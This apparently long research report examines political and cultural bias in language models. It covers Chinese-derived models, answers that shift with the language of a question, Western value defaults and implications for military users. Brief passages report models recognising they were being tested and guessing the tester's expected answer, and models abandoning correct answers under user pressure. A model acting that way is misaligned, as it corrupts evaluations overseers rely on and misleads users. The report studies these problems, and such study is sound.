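The findings on products built on Chinese models matter most for governments outside China. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received 100 million yen in grants from Japan's economy ministry, built a model on Qwen 2.5. Asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one answer said it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". When a question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japan's control. When the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it described the islands as Chinese territory since ancient times. A briefing on the dispute could easily contain both names.

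NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek V3, gave a balanced answer to a question about Taiwan's history "as its own country". When Colville and colleagues misspelled "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. They suggest that the error made the model revert to its original training. But they repeated doubtful questions only three times, and chatbots can give different answers to identical prompts, so chance could also explain the difference.

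Adapting a Chinese model can also add another government's viewpoint. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen 2.5. When asked in English, the model described allegations of Emirati abuses in prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and repeated the Emirati government's denial.

### When Chinese models criticise Beijing

More recent tests show that not all Chinese models defend the government. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an October study for the testing company Vals AI, asked models from several countries hundreds of open-ended questions about China. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and described the violations as extensively documented. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated Beijing's narratives.

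Ozerov scored answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or supports government authority on questions of value. The score describes a model's stance well, but because it combines factual claims with political values, a high score does not necessarily mean that the model got its facts wrong.

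The pro-China lean came mainly from the models' answers rather than their refusals. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. The Chinese standard would encourage this because it limits refusals about China's political system, although Ozerov's results cannot show that the standard caused it. Non-Chinese models can refuse just as often. In the repeat of the state-media study on newer models, *Model Audit* reports refusal rates of 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

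Ozerov also found that a model's apparent surroundings could change its answers. In one test, Ozerov used a system prompt to tell the model it was running inside a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when the company was in the United States, and some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China. A developer could have trained this difference deliberately, or the models could have learned from ordinary text that people in different countries expect different answers.

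Requiring a yes or no instead of a written answer also changed the results, sometimes substantially. When limited to yes or no, the models more often recognised that they were being tested and reasoned about which answer the tester expected. Ozerov then ran Chinese models inside software that lets them work as coding agents, where they typically refused less often and gave fewer pro-China answers. That is encouraging for users of agents, but an agent that searches and summarises foreign news might behave differently from one designed for programming.

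Political positions also appeared in tasks that did not ask for an opinion. Some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Avoiding Chinese products would therefore not keep every such term out of routine work. The terms are easy to miss in a long document or a map label, especially if the reader is checking for something else.

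Most of these audits focus on subjects that are sensitive in China, but a model's origin may matter more on other subjects. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) examined answers to 36,000 writing prompts on 60 political issues. It reports that the prompt's language had the larger effect on questions about China, while the developer's country better predicted bias on American governance and foreign policy. A Chinese model that answers questions about Taiwan acceptably in English could still describe American policy differently from an American model.

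### What this means for military users

An armed force can use a Chinese model without knowing it. Colville and colleagues report that 39% of the adapted models shared on the site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 were built on Qwen models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the spread of downloadable Chinese models to change which countries' technology others rely on. Many of the licences do not require a company to say which model it built on. A contractor might therefore buy a translation or summarising tool without learning that it runs on Qwen, and a ban on Chinese models would not keep the tool out unless someone traced its origin.

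Military use could also reveal a bias that a public demonstration does not show. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so a model there cannot search the web for other accounts. If web search explains why Kimi's website gave more balanced answers, the same model on a closed network would behave more like the downloadable version. A good internal library might help, but the model's answers would depend on what the library contained.

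Armed forces may also compress a model to fit the hardware in a vehicle or a field headquarters. Colville and colleagues cite cases in which compression brought back Chinese information control that developers had trained out of a model. In their own tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 gave different answers to one question about Uyghur culture depending on which company hosted it, though the model was nominally the same. A test of the original model may therefore be a poor guide to how the compressed copy that soldiers use will behave.

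The risk is harder to see when software uses only a short output. Ozerov found that some models designed for quick classification and decisions assigned high probabilities to pro-China positions. Suppose an allied headquarters uses such a model to sort reports about the South China Sea by urgency. If the model treats Chinese patrols as routine law enforcement and Philippine ones as provocations, it could rank reports about the Chinese patrols lower. An analyst would see the ranking, but no slogan or refusal that would reveal the reason for it.

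## How the answer changes with the language of the question

Some American models, like Chinese ones, answer differently depending on the language of the question. Three recent American models all side with Ukraine on the war, but much more strongly in Ukrainian than in Russian. An older version of ChatGPT gave lower death tolls for airstrikes when asked in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Other models answer almost identically in several languages, and in small languages poor comprehension may explain part of the difference.

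### Why one model gives different answers

A model shares only part of what it has learned between languages. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that, across the ten languages it tested, models represented the subject of a question (France, say) and the relation it asks about (capital) in a common form, but the final step, which produces the answer, was specific to each language. The answer can therefore depend on how texts in the language of the question usually describe the subject.

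Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied how OLMo, an open model trained mostly on English, learned facts in different languages. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the training documents in which each fact's subject and answer appeared together. The model was more likely to recall facts that had more of these documents (r = 0.93, with the counts on a log scale). Some facts that were rare in one language carried over from English, but only certain kinds, typically those involving names. Larger models may not solve the problem. In *ECLeKTic* (2025), the larger Qwen 2.5 models answered more questions correctly but were no better, in relative terms, at transferring knowledge between languages.

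The same process can favour one nation's version of a disputed story. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions in 12 languages. Alexander Popov, Russia's candidate for the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of the answers in Russian and 48% of those in other languages. His rival Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly all answers in every language, so the Russian answers usually added Popov without dropping Marconi. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language explained almost none of the effect, although that is a crude measure of how much text about the inventor was in a model's training data. The models nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the study cannot separate the effect of a question in Russian from that of an answer in Russian.

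The language of a question is also a clue to who is asking. In post-training, a model may learn that different users prefer different answers. Ozerov found that Chinese models became less pro-China when told they were running inside an American company, which suggests that such clues affect answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate language from identity. He gave three models personal dilemmas with a sentence such as "I am from India", sometimes in English and sometimes in the user's own language. With the country stated both times, switching from English to the user's language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly more group-oriented and Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The shifts are small, and their opposite directions suggest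 that developers' training choices affect how a model responds to the clue.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Maxim Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* reports the widest test so far. In September 2026 he had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with the ten pairs of pro-Russian and pro-Ukrainian statements described earlier. In one pair, the first statement is that a fair peace requires Ukraine to accept Russian sovereignty over Crimea, and the second is that it requires Russia to accept Ukrainian sovereignty. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores.

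The balance for a language is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. It ranges from −100 to +100, and a negative balance favours Ukraine. The subtraction cancels any general tendency to agree more in some languages than in others.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
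| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models favoured Ukraine in every language, most strongly in Ukrainian and least in Sango. Chupilkin gave each of 197 countries the average balance of its official languages. The mean across countries was −47.9, which is 3 points from the Russian score and almost 23 from the Ukrainian one. Most of the gap between Russian and Ukrainian therefore comes from how strongly the models favour Ukraine in Ukrainian.

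The country scores correlate with public opinion and government policy on Russia and Ukraine. In 35 countries with survey data, those with more Russia-leaning scores tended to view Russia more favourably (r = 0.57). Such countries also tended to support Ukraine less in six UN votes (r = 0.38, 183 countries) and to give it less aid relative to GDP (r = −0.71, 41 donors). The scores account for about 32% of the variation in opinion, 15% in votes and 50% in aid (r²). The relationships had the same direction in all three models and hardly changed when Chupilkin left out any one pair of statements.

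The correlation with public opinion is less precise than it looks, because Chupilkin's 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.62 accounts only for the choice of statements and variation in the models' answers. If the 35 countries were a random sample, the usual formula would give an interval of about 0.29 to 0.76.

### What else could produce the pattern

Poor comprehension would pull a balance towards zero. A model that would score −55 with perfect comprehension would score −27.5 if it understood only half of the statements and rated the rest at random, because random ratings favour neither side. That is almost exactly the score for Sango. The Central African Republic, where Sango is an official language, has the most Russia-leaning score of any country. Chupilkin points out that Russian military personnel have supported its army, but the score may partly reflect how little Sango text the models have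 seen.

Software translated the statements and checked the translations, but no one independently confirmed that the statements meant the same in every language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that translation errors add noise to multilingual tests but do not fully explain why models do worse in languages with little available text. Better translations would help, but models might still misunderstand the statements in some languages.

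Neither problem can explain the whole pattern. Models are trained on far more Russian than Latvian, so poor comprehension should push the Latvian score closer to zero, yet Latvia has the second most pro-Ukrainian score of any country, followed by Lithuania and Estonia. Researchers could check comprehension of the smaller languages by adding pairs of uncontroversial statements, one true and one false, such as "Kyiv is the capital of Ukraine" and "Kyiv is the capital of Poland". If a model separated these only half as clearly in Sango as in Swedish, its Sango score on the war would deserve little weight.

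The correlations also do not show which training text, if any, causes them. Chupilkin suggests information warfare as a possible cause, and the experiment by Waight and colleagues with Chinese state media shows that such material can influence a model's answers. But ordinary journalism could produce the same correlations, because newspapers and voters in one country often share a view of Russia. The correlations could also arise if a model infers the user's nationality from the language and adjusts its answers. To test this, researchers could put the statements in English and add "I am from Latvia". If that shifted the answers as much as asking in Latvian does, differences between English and Latvian text would not be needed to explain the shift.

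### Death tolls in the languages of attacker and attacked

For military users, a number can matter more than a degree of agreement. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, drawn at random from a database of conflict events. They named the attacker, date and place in each question and asked it 50 times in each of the conflict's two languages.

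The estimated number of deaths was 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (standard error 11 points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (standard error 12 points). These percentages are relative to the midpoint of the two estimates, so a 34% gap means about 71 deaths estimated in Hebrew for every 100 in Arabic. The amount of text in each language is unlikely to explain the gaps, because the estimates were higher in the language of the people attacked whether it had far more speakers than the other language, as Arabic does, or far fewer, as Kurdish does.

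The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe another event, when asked in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew and seven in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, GPT-3.5 often described the deaths of 13 Turks in a cave, apparently captives whom the Kurdish armed group PKK killed in 2021. If these evasive answers counted as zero deaths, the average gap would exceed 50%.

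The lower Hebrew estimates were probably closer to the truth on average than the Arabic ones. Where Arabic newspapers had reported a death toll, their figures matched the database, while GPT-3.5's were significantly higher in both Arabic and Hebrew. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused the death tolls of these strikes with those of deadlier, better-known ones, or with running totals for a whole conflict, and that such figures are more common in the language of the people attacked. They found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, and it gave one death where the database had five.

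The answers differed in their descriptions as well as their numbers. When the researchers asked what had happened in each Israeli strike, the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

A check of GPT-4 on ten strikes per conflict found gaps in the same direction, although the model gave fewer exact numbers. Both models are now old, and a current model with web search could look up reports of a strike. The gap of a third is therefore evidence of how the error arises, but a poor estimate of how large it is today.

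### The Policy Genome audit

In January 2026 the Policy Genome project published an audit of six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The project's founder asked each chatbot seven questions based on Russian disinformation about the war, such as whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. In 5% to 19% of cases they presented a documented fact as a matter of perspective.

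DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin language in 29% of its answers in Russian, for example by calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup", and another 14% were misleading (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). Samokhodskyi describes DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers as entirely accurate, whereas Nilsson-Julien rates most of them fully or partly accurate. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English.

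Each language had only seven questions, so these percentages represent very few answers. DeepSeek's 29% is two answers out of seven, and the 14% rated misleading is one. If two endorsements were distributed at random among its seven Russian and seven English answers, both would be in Russian 23% of the time. Alice's result is much harder to explain by chance, since six of its seven Russian answers endorsed propaganda.

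Alice's behaviour also suggests a cause other than training text. When asked about Bucha in English, it displayed an accurate answer and then replaced it with a refusal. A filter outside the model probably did this, so Yandex's rules for each language may matter as much as what the model has learned. The project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the audit does not aim to "prove intent or infer causality". Samokhodskyi later described the patterns as "structural", which is a stronger claim than seven questions can support.

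### Where language matters less

Other tests have found smaller effects. Salnikov and colleagues repeated their test of rival historical accounts in Russian, French and Chinese, and the results differed only marginally from those in English. Their test recorded which side a model chose, so it could miss a change in how strongly the model favoured that side. The models Chupilkin tested would have chosen Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian, so a test of that kind would have missed the 25-point gap between the two languages.

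Results also depend on which languages are tested. ISD, which did not test Russian, found that the language of a query had little effect on how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources. These sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 in German and French. In a NewsGuard audit of seven languages, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, chatbots failed on 55% of news questions in Russian, 43% in English and 34% in French. NewsGuard attributed the high failure rates in Russian and Chinese to poorer sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages.

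Models also differ in how much their answers change with the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is unreliable because it refused 42% of the questions in that language.

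A model adapted for one country may still be vulnerable to disinformation in a neighbour's language. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models adapted for post-Soviet languages. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

### Two analysts and a cross-language check

Suppose two analysts from allied countries ask the same model how many people an airstrike killed. One asks in the attacker's language and gets 14, and the other asks in the language of the people attacked and gets 20, roughly the gap that Steinert and Kazenwadel measured. Each might assume the other's figure came from different national sources, when both came from the same model. The true number could be eight, so splitting the difference at 17 would be less prudent than it looks.

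Two analysts who give a model the same report may still get different interpretations if they prompt it in different languages. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked a model to analyse a Ukrainian civil society document, using equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian. The Russian analysis treated the activists as illegitimate elites undermining democratic mandates, while the Ukrainian one treated them as legitimate participants in democratic debate. The test covered only one document on a divisive subject, but it shows that the prompt's language can affect how a model interprets a text as well as what it recalls.

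Asking the same question in several languages and comparing the answers would have revealed the gaps in death tolls, the strikes that GPT-3.5 denied only in the attacker's language, and Popov's absence from many answers in languages other than Russian. Questions about a conflict should be tested in the languages of both sides, because testing only in English would reveal none of these differences.

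One answer per language is not enough to measure a model's lean, however. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, and measured how far supposedly neutral passages leaned towards either side. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the consistent variation as the choice of model. But it explained only 7.4% of all the variation, while differences between prompts in the same language and on the same topic explained 88%. Averaging over different prompts reduces that noise in proportion to their number, so about 12 prompts per language would bring it down to the size of the language effect (88 ÷ 7.4). Nearly all of the language effect also changed with the topic, so an armed force could not measure a model's lean in Russian once and subtract it from every later answer.

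The prompts should also avoid suggesting an answer. A model that accepts a user's false premise in one language may be deferring to the user or may lack the relevant knowledge in that language. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) distinguishes these causes by asking first without pressure, then checking whether the model keeps its answer under pressure. The study found that models with equal overall rates of agreement can fail for different reasons, and that a model can answer correctly without pressure and still change its answer under pressure.

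Errors common to all the languages would pass the check. GPT-3.5's death tolls were too high in both Hebrew and Arabic, and a model biased equally towards one country in every language would look consistent. When the answers differ between languages, the check does not show which one is right, so for the airstrike the analysts would still need a source outside the model, such as local reporting or the event database that Steinert and Kazenwadel used.

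## How models default to the values of a few societies

When a question has no factual answer, such as how much say parents should have in a marriage, models tend to answer as people in northern Europe and the English-speaking countries would. Current models describe other publics fairly accurately when the prompt names the country, but there is little sign that their default answers have become more representative. Small changes in a question can also change the measured values considerably. The effect of these defaults on judgements about foreign leaders is mostly inferred, because few tests compare a model's simulated governments with real ones.

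### Measuring the distance between a model and a public

Researchers usually take questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, authority and politics since 1981. They ask a model the same questions, place its answers on the same scales as each country's average, and compute the distance between the model and each country.

Suppose two questions ask how important religion is and how acceptable divorce is, each scored from 0 to 1. A model answers 0.10 and 0.90, while the averages in country C are 0.70 and 0.10. The distance between the model and the country is √(0.60² + 0.80²) = 1.00. The table adds two more invented countries and shows what might happen if the prompt told the model to answer as someone from each country.

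| Country | Public's averages (religion, divorce) | Distance from default answer | Model's answer with country named | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16, 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.34, 0.58 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46, 0.42 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.58, 0.26 | 0.20 |

By default, the model is ten times as far from C as from A. Naming the country cuts the average distance from 0.53 to 0.20 but makes the answer for A worse.

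Three of the studies below place models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which combines ten survey questions into two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, equality and participation.

Averages can hide disagreement. If half of a population answers 0 and the other half answers 1, a model that answers 0.5 matches the average but no one's actual answer. Some researchers therefore compare the share of people who chose each option with the probability the model assigns to it.

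### The founding studies

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used this second method on one Anthropic model, with 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, the model strongly favoured one answer where people's views varied much more. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

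*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map with 107 countries and territories. The researchers asked each question in ten slightly different ways and averaged the results, but used only one wording for GPT-3. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed more on the traditional–secular scale.

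The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where the answer improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

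Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. It helped most where the default was far off, and could make an answer worse if it was already close.

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) looked for a Western lean in ordinary Arabic tasks instead of survey answers. The researchers collected 20,368 names, foods, places and other items associated with Arab or Western culture, and 628 sentences from social media with one such item missing. In 250 of the sentences, the context clearly called for an Arab item. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western items in the gap. The models gave the Western item a higher probability in roughly 40% to 65% of comparisons, whereas a model that used the context well would almost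 never have done so. Random choice would give 50%, so this shows that the models made little use of the context, not that they had a strong bias toward Western culture.

Other tasks showed clearer differences. The models used "poor" more often in stories about characters with Arab names and "wealthy" more often in stories about characters with Western names. Most of the models were also better at recognising Western place names in Arabic text, by up to 20 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

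Even models trained only on Arabic showed a Western bias. Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic training text and found that Wikipedia had the most Western content, because many of its Arabic articles discuss Western subjects. Local news and tweets had the least. Adding text in a language therefore does not guarantee better coverage of the societies that speak it.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

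The best evidence on current models is *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. Each model estimated what share of people would choose each answer. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest position on the map. Placing every country at the map's centre would have been more accurate, with an average distance of 0.40.

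Naming the country reduced the average distance by 61% to 71%, to between 0.15 and 0.24. In the earlier study by Tao and colleagues, it reduced GPT-4o's distance by 35%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different scales and countries, and Tao and colleagues asked for one person's answer instead of an estimate for a population. Still, models seem to have become much better at describing a country when asked about it by name. There is no comparable evidence that their default answers have improved.

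Iran had the smallest average error, while four of the five largest were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so the errors did not simply grow with distance from the West.

The models' pictures of countries were also out of date. On average, they best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, depending on the model, and adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. In countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the change. They did worse in the six countries that had turned back towards earlier values, where only four of the 24 combinations of country and model reproduced both the sharp turn and at least half of the movement around it. An analyst who asks about a society in upheaval may therefore get a description of how it used to be.

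The phrasing of the request also affects how closely a model's answers match local opinion. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers differed from the local public's by 0.34. The gap hardly changed when the prompt said the user came from the country. It fell to 0.31 when the model was asked to answer as a person from there, and to 0.27 when it was asked to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was no better than role-play.

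Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the researchers collected one answer per question and a single answer cannot match a divided public. Answers improved most on subjects such as religion and gender roles. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult, and these may matter more to an analyst judging how stable a government is.

Two studies suggest that newer models still default to Western values when they give advice or choose between courses of action. *CCD-Bench* (2025) offered 17 models several culturally valid responses to the same dilemmas, and every model chose the Nordic one most often. In the study of personal dilemmas described earlier, Jeripity Venkata found that three models' advice was more individualist than local survey answers by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale, with the largest gap, 1.85 points, for Nigeria. The exact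 size of these gaps means little, because model judges scored the advice and their scores are not really in the same units as a rescaled survey average.

Chinese models have a similar lean. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test by Tao and colleagues on 12 models, mostly older and smaller ones. Ten models, four of them Chinese, answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. Haslett and colleagues also found that Chinese models answer moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people.

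### Whether the answers reflect stable values

The main objection to these studies is that a model may have no stable values to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) put 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the publics of 15 countries. Changing the presentation could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

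Khan and colleagues also showed that a forced choice can create a preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in one country or another, its answers implied a ranking of nationalities. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. Forced-choice tests of geopolitical bias could create preferences in the same way.

The tone of the instructions can also change a model's position on the map. When Nguyen and Ahmad used neutral, friendly and combative versions of the same instructions, Mistral-7B moved by 2.41 units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the original study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Llama 3.1 could not be placed on the map because it refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, which are among those that best distinguish countries.

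Even the way software selects a model's words can change the result. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked a small Mistral model to reason before answering. When the software always chose the most probable next token, the model's distance from the American public was 0.188, more than twice the distance between Germans and Iranians. When it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, the distance fell to 0.022, about the distance between two Western countries.

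There are several replies to this objection, though none removes it:

- Averaging over many questions can cancel some of the instability. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, found that reversing the options barely changed average scores, and the scores in the two orders were strongly correlated across models (r = 0.93 for multiple-choice questions). However, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on texts expressing opinions, and there a reversal usually flipped the direction of the measured effect.
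- Unstable answers can still be consistently unlike people's. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models, but no order made them resemble human choices.
- Decisions may be steadier than statements about values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that wording moderately affected the values that models described as their own, but hardly affected decisions in which they had to apply a given value.
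- Some preferences survive a change of order. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites a study of 23 models with 97% consistency when the two options in a question traded places. That rules out random choice, but a consistent forced choice could still disappear once the model may answer "no preference".

Khan and colleagues accept that their results do not make such tests fundamentally invalid. The general lean towards self-expression has appeared in many models, and the Arabic tasks and the advice study gave similar results without asking models about their values. A model's exact position on the map and the ranking of models that lie close together are much less reliable.

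### When a nationality becomes a stereotype

A model asked to answer as someone from a particular country can exaggerate what makes that country different. Durmus and colleagues tested a model on a survey question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. In the survey, about 31% of both Russians and Americans called it unacceptable, and 42% of Russians called it acceptable. Asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. The explanation sounds informed, so a reader who had not seen the survey would have little reason to doubt it.

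The advice for Japanese users was more group-oriented than Japanese survey answers. Jeripity Venkata suspects a stereotype, which is plausible, but Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. Advice that was much the same for every country could therefore be more group-oriented than the Japanese answers without any stereotype.

Models can also adapt too little. In the study of everyday tasks, models suggested only slightly smaller restaurant tips when the prompt specified a setting in Japan, where tipping is considered rude.

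A simulated population may have the right averages but consist of unrealistic people. In real surveys, people's answers to different questions are linked. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links in models and in people. The Mistral set-up that came closest to American averages had a distance of 1.62 on this measure, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The models were small, but the result suggests that a simulated opponent built from survey averages could give a typical answer to each question and still combine its views in a way that few real people do.

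### From public values to foreign leaders

Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that a foreign leader reasons as they would. Suppose a president refuses to give up a shrine in exchange for a trade deal that would raise incomes. An analyst who puts prosperity first may mistake the refusal for a bargaining tactic. If the analyst then consults a model with similar default values, it may well produce the same interpretation, which will look like independent support.

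No experiment described above directly tests for mirror-imaging by models. The surveys measure the public's values, and a leader may think quite differently or depend on a small circle of supporters. The results make mirror-imaging plausible, but they do not show how often it would happen or whether it would be worse than mirror-imaging by an analyst working without a model.

The evidence for missed details in foreign text is somewhat more direct. Naous and colleagues found that models are worse at recognising Arabic place names, so a report about a village might not appear when an analyst searches for that village. Religious references and kinship terms could cause subtler errors. A politician who compares an agreement to Hudaybiyya, the truce that Muhammad made with the Meccans in 628, may be defending a compromise or hinting that it is temporary. "Cousin" in an Arabic message may mean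 a close relative, a member of the wider family or someone the writer is addressing politely. A current model could probably explain these meanings if asked, but the greater risk is that its summary omits the phrase and the reader doesn't know to ask about it.

### Models that play foreign governments

Armed forces might also use models to simulate opponents. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists predicting an adversary's moves among possible future uses, and notes that leaders in a crisis often need to see the situation from their opponents' point of view. A simulated opponent that reasoned like a Western planner would give them poor training for this.

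The most useful direct test is the Security Council simulation by Choi and colleagues, described earlier, because it compares models' decisions with real ones. When playing Russia, GPT-4o-mini opposed almost every draft resolution, which looks more like a caricature of an obstructive power than a Western government's reasoning. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error when playing China, supporting too many drafts. These results don't fit simple mirror-imaging, and a planner could not correct for both errors with a single rule.

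Other simulations reveal less about whether models portray foreign leaders accurately. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a model reads background material and makes economic, security and diplomatic decisions for five governments over two rounds. The prompt tells it to act as an analyst at a large think tank, so its decisions reflect one analyst's idea of all five governments. A mistaken assumption could affect every side, and the governments' moves might fit together neatly only because they share it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* uses invented, anonymised nations, which helps to isolate a model's general behaviour but cannot show how the model would play a real leader.

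A better test would use decisions that governments made after a model's training data ended. Researchers could give the model and a group of regional specialists the same information from before each decision, and ask both to predict what the government would do. They could also compare asking the model to predict the leader's choice with asking it to play the leader, since that difference mattered in the survey experiments. Predictions that leaned towards what a Western government would have done would be evidence of mirror-imaging, while predictions more extreme than the leader's choices would suggest a stereotype.

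## Whether crisis advice depends on which country asks

In the main test of this question, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, every model recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to China or Russia. In a later test on nuclear crises, newer models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often for North Korea and least often for the United States. Either pattern may reflect differences in the states' weapons, doctrines and histories rather than bias. No test so far has separated those differences from the effect of a country's name.

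### Four hundred scenarios with interchangeable countries

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built the main test with Scale AI, a company that also develops planning software for the US military. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 400 scenarios, written by specialists in international relations, with 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances.

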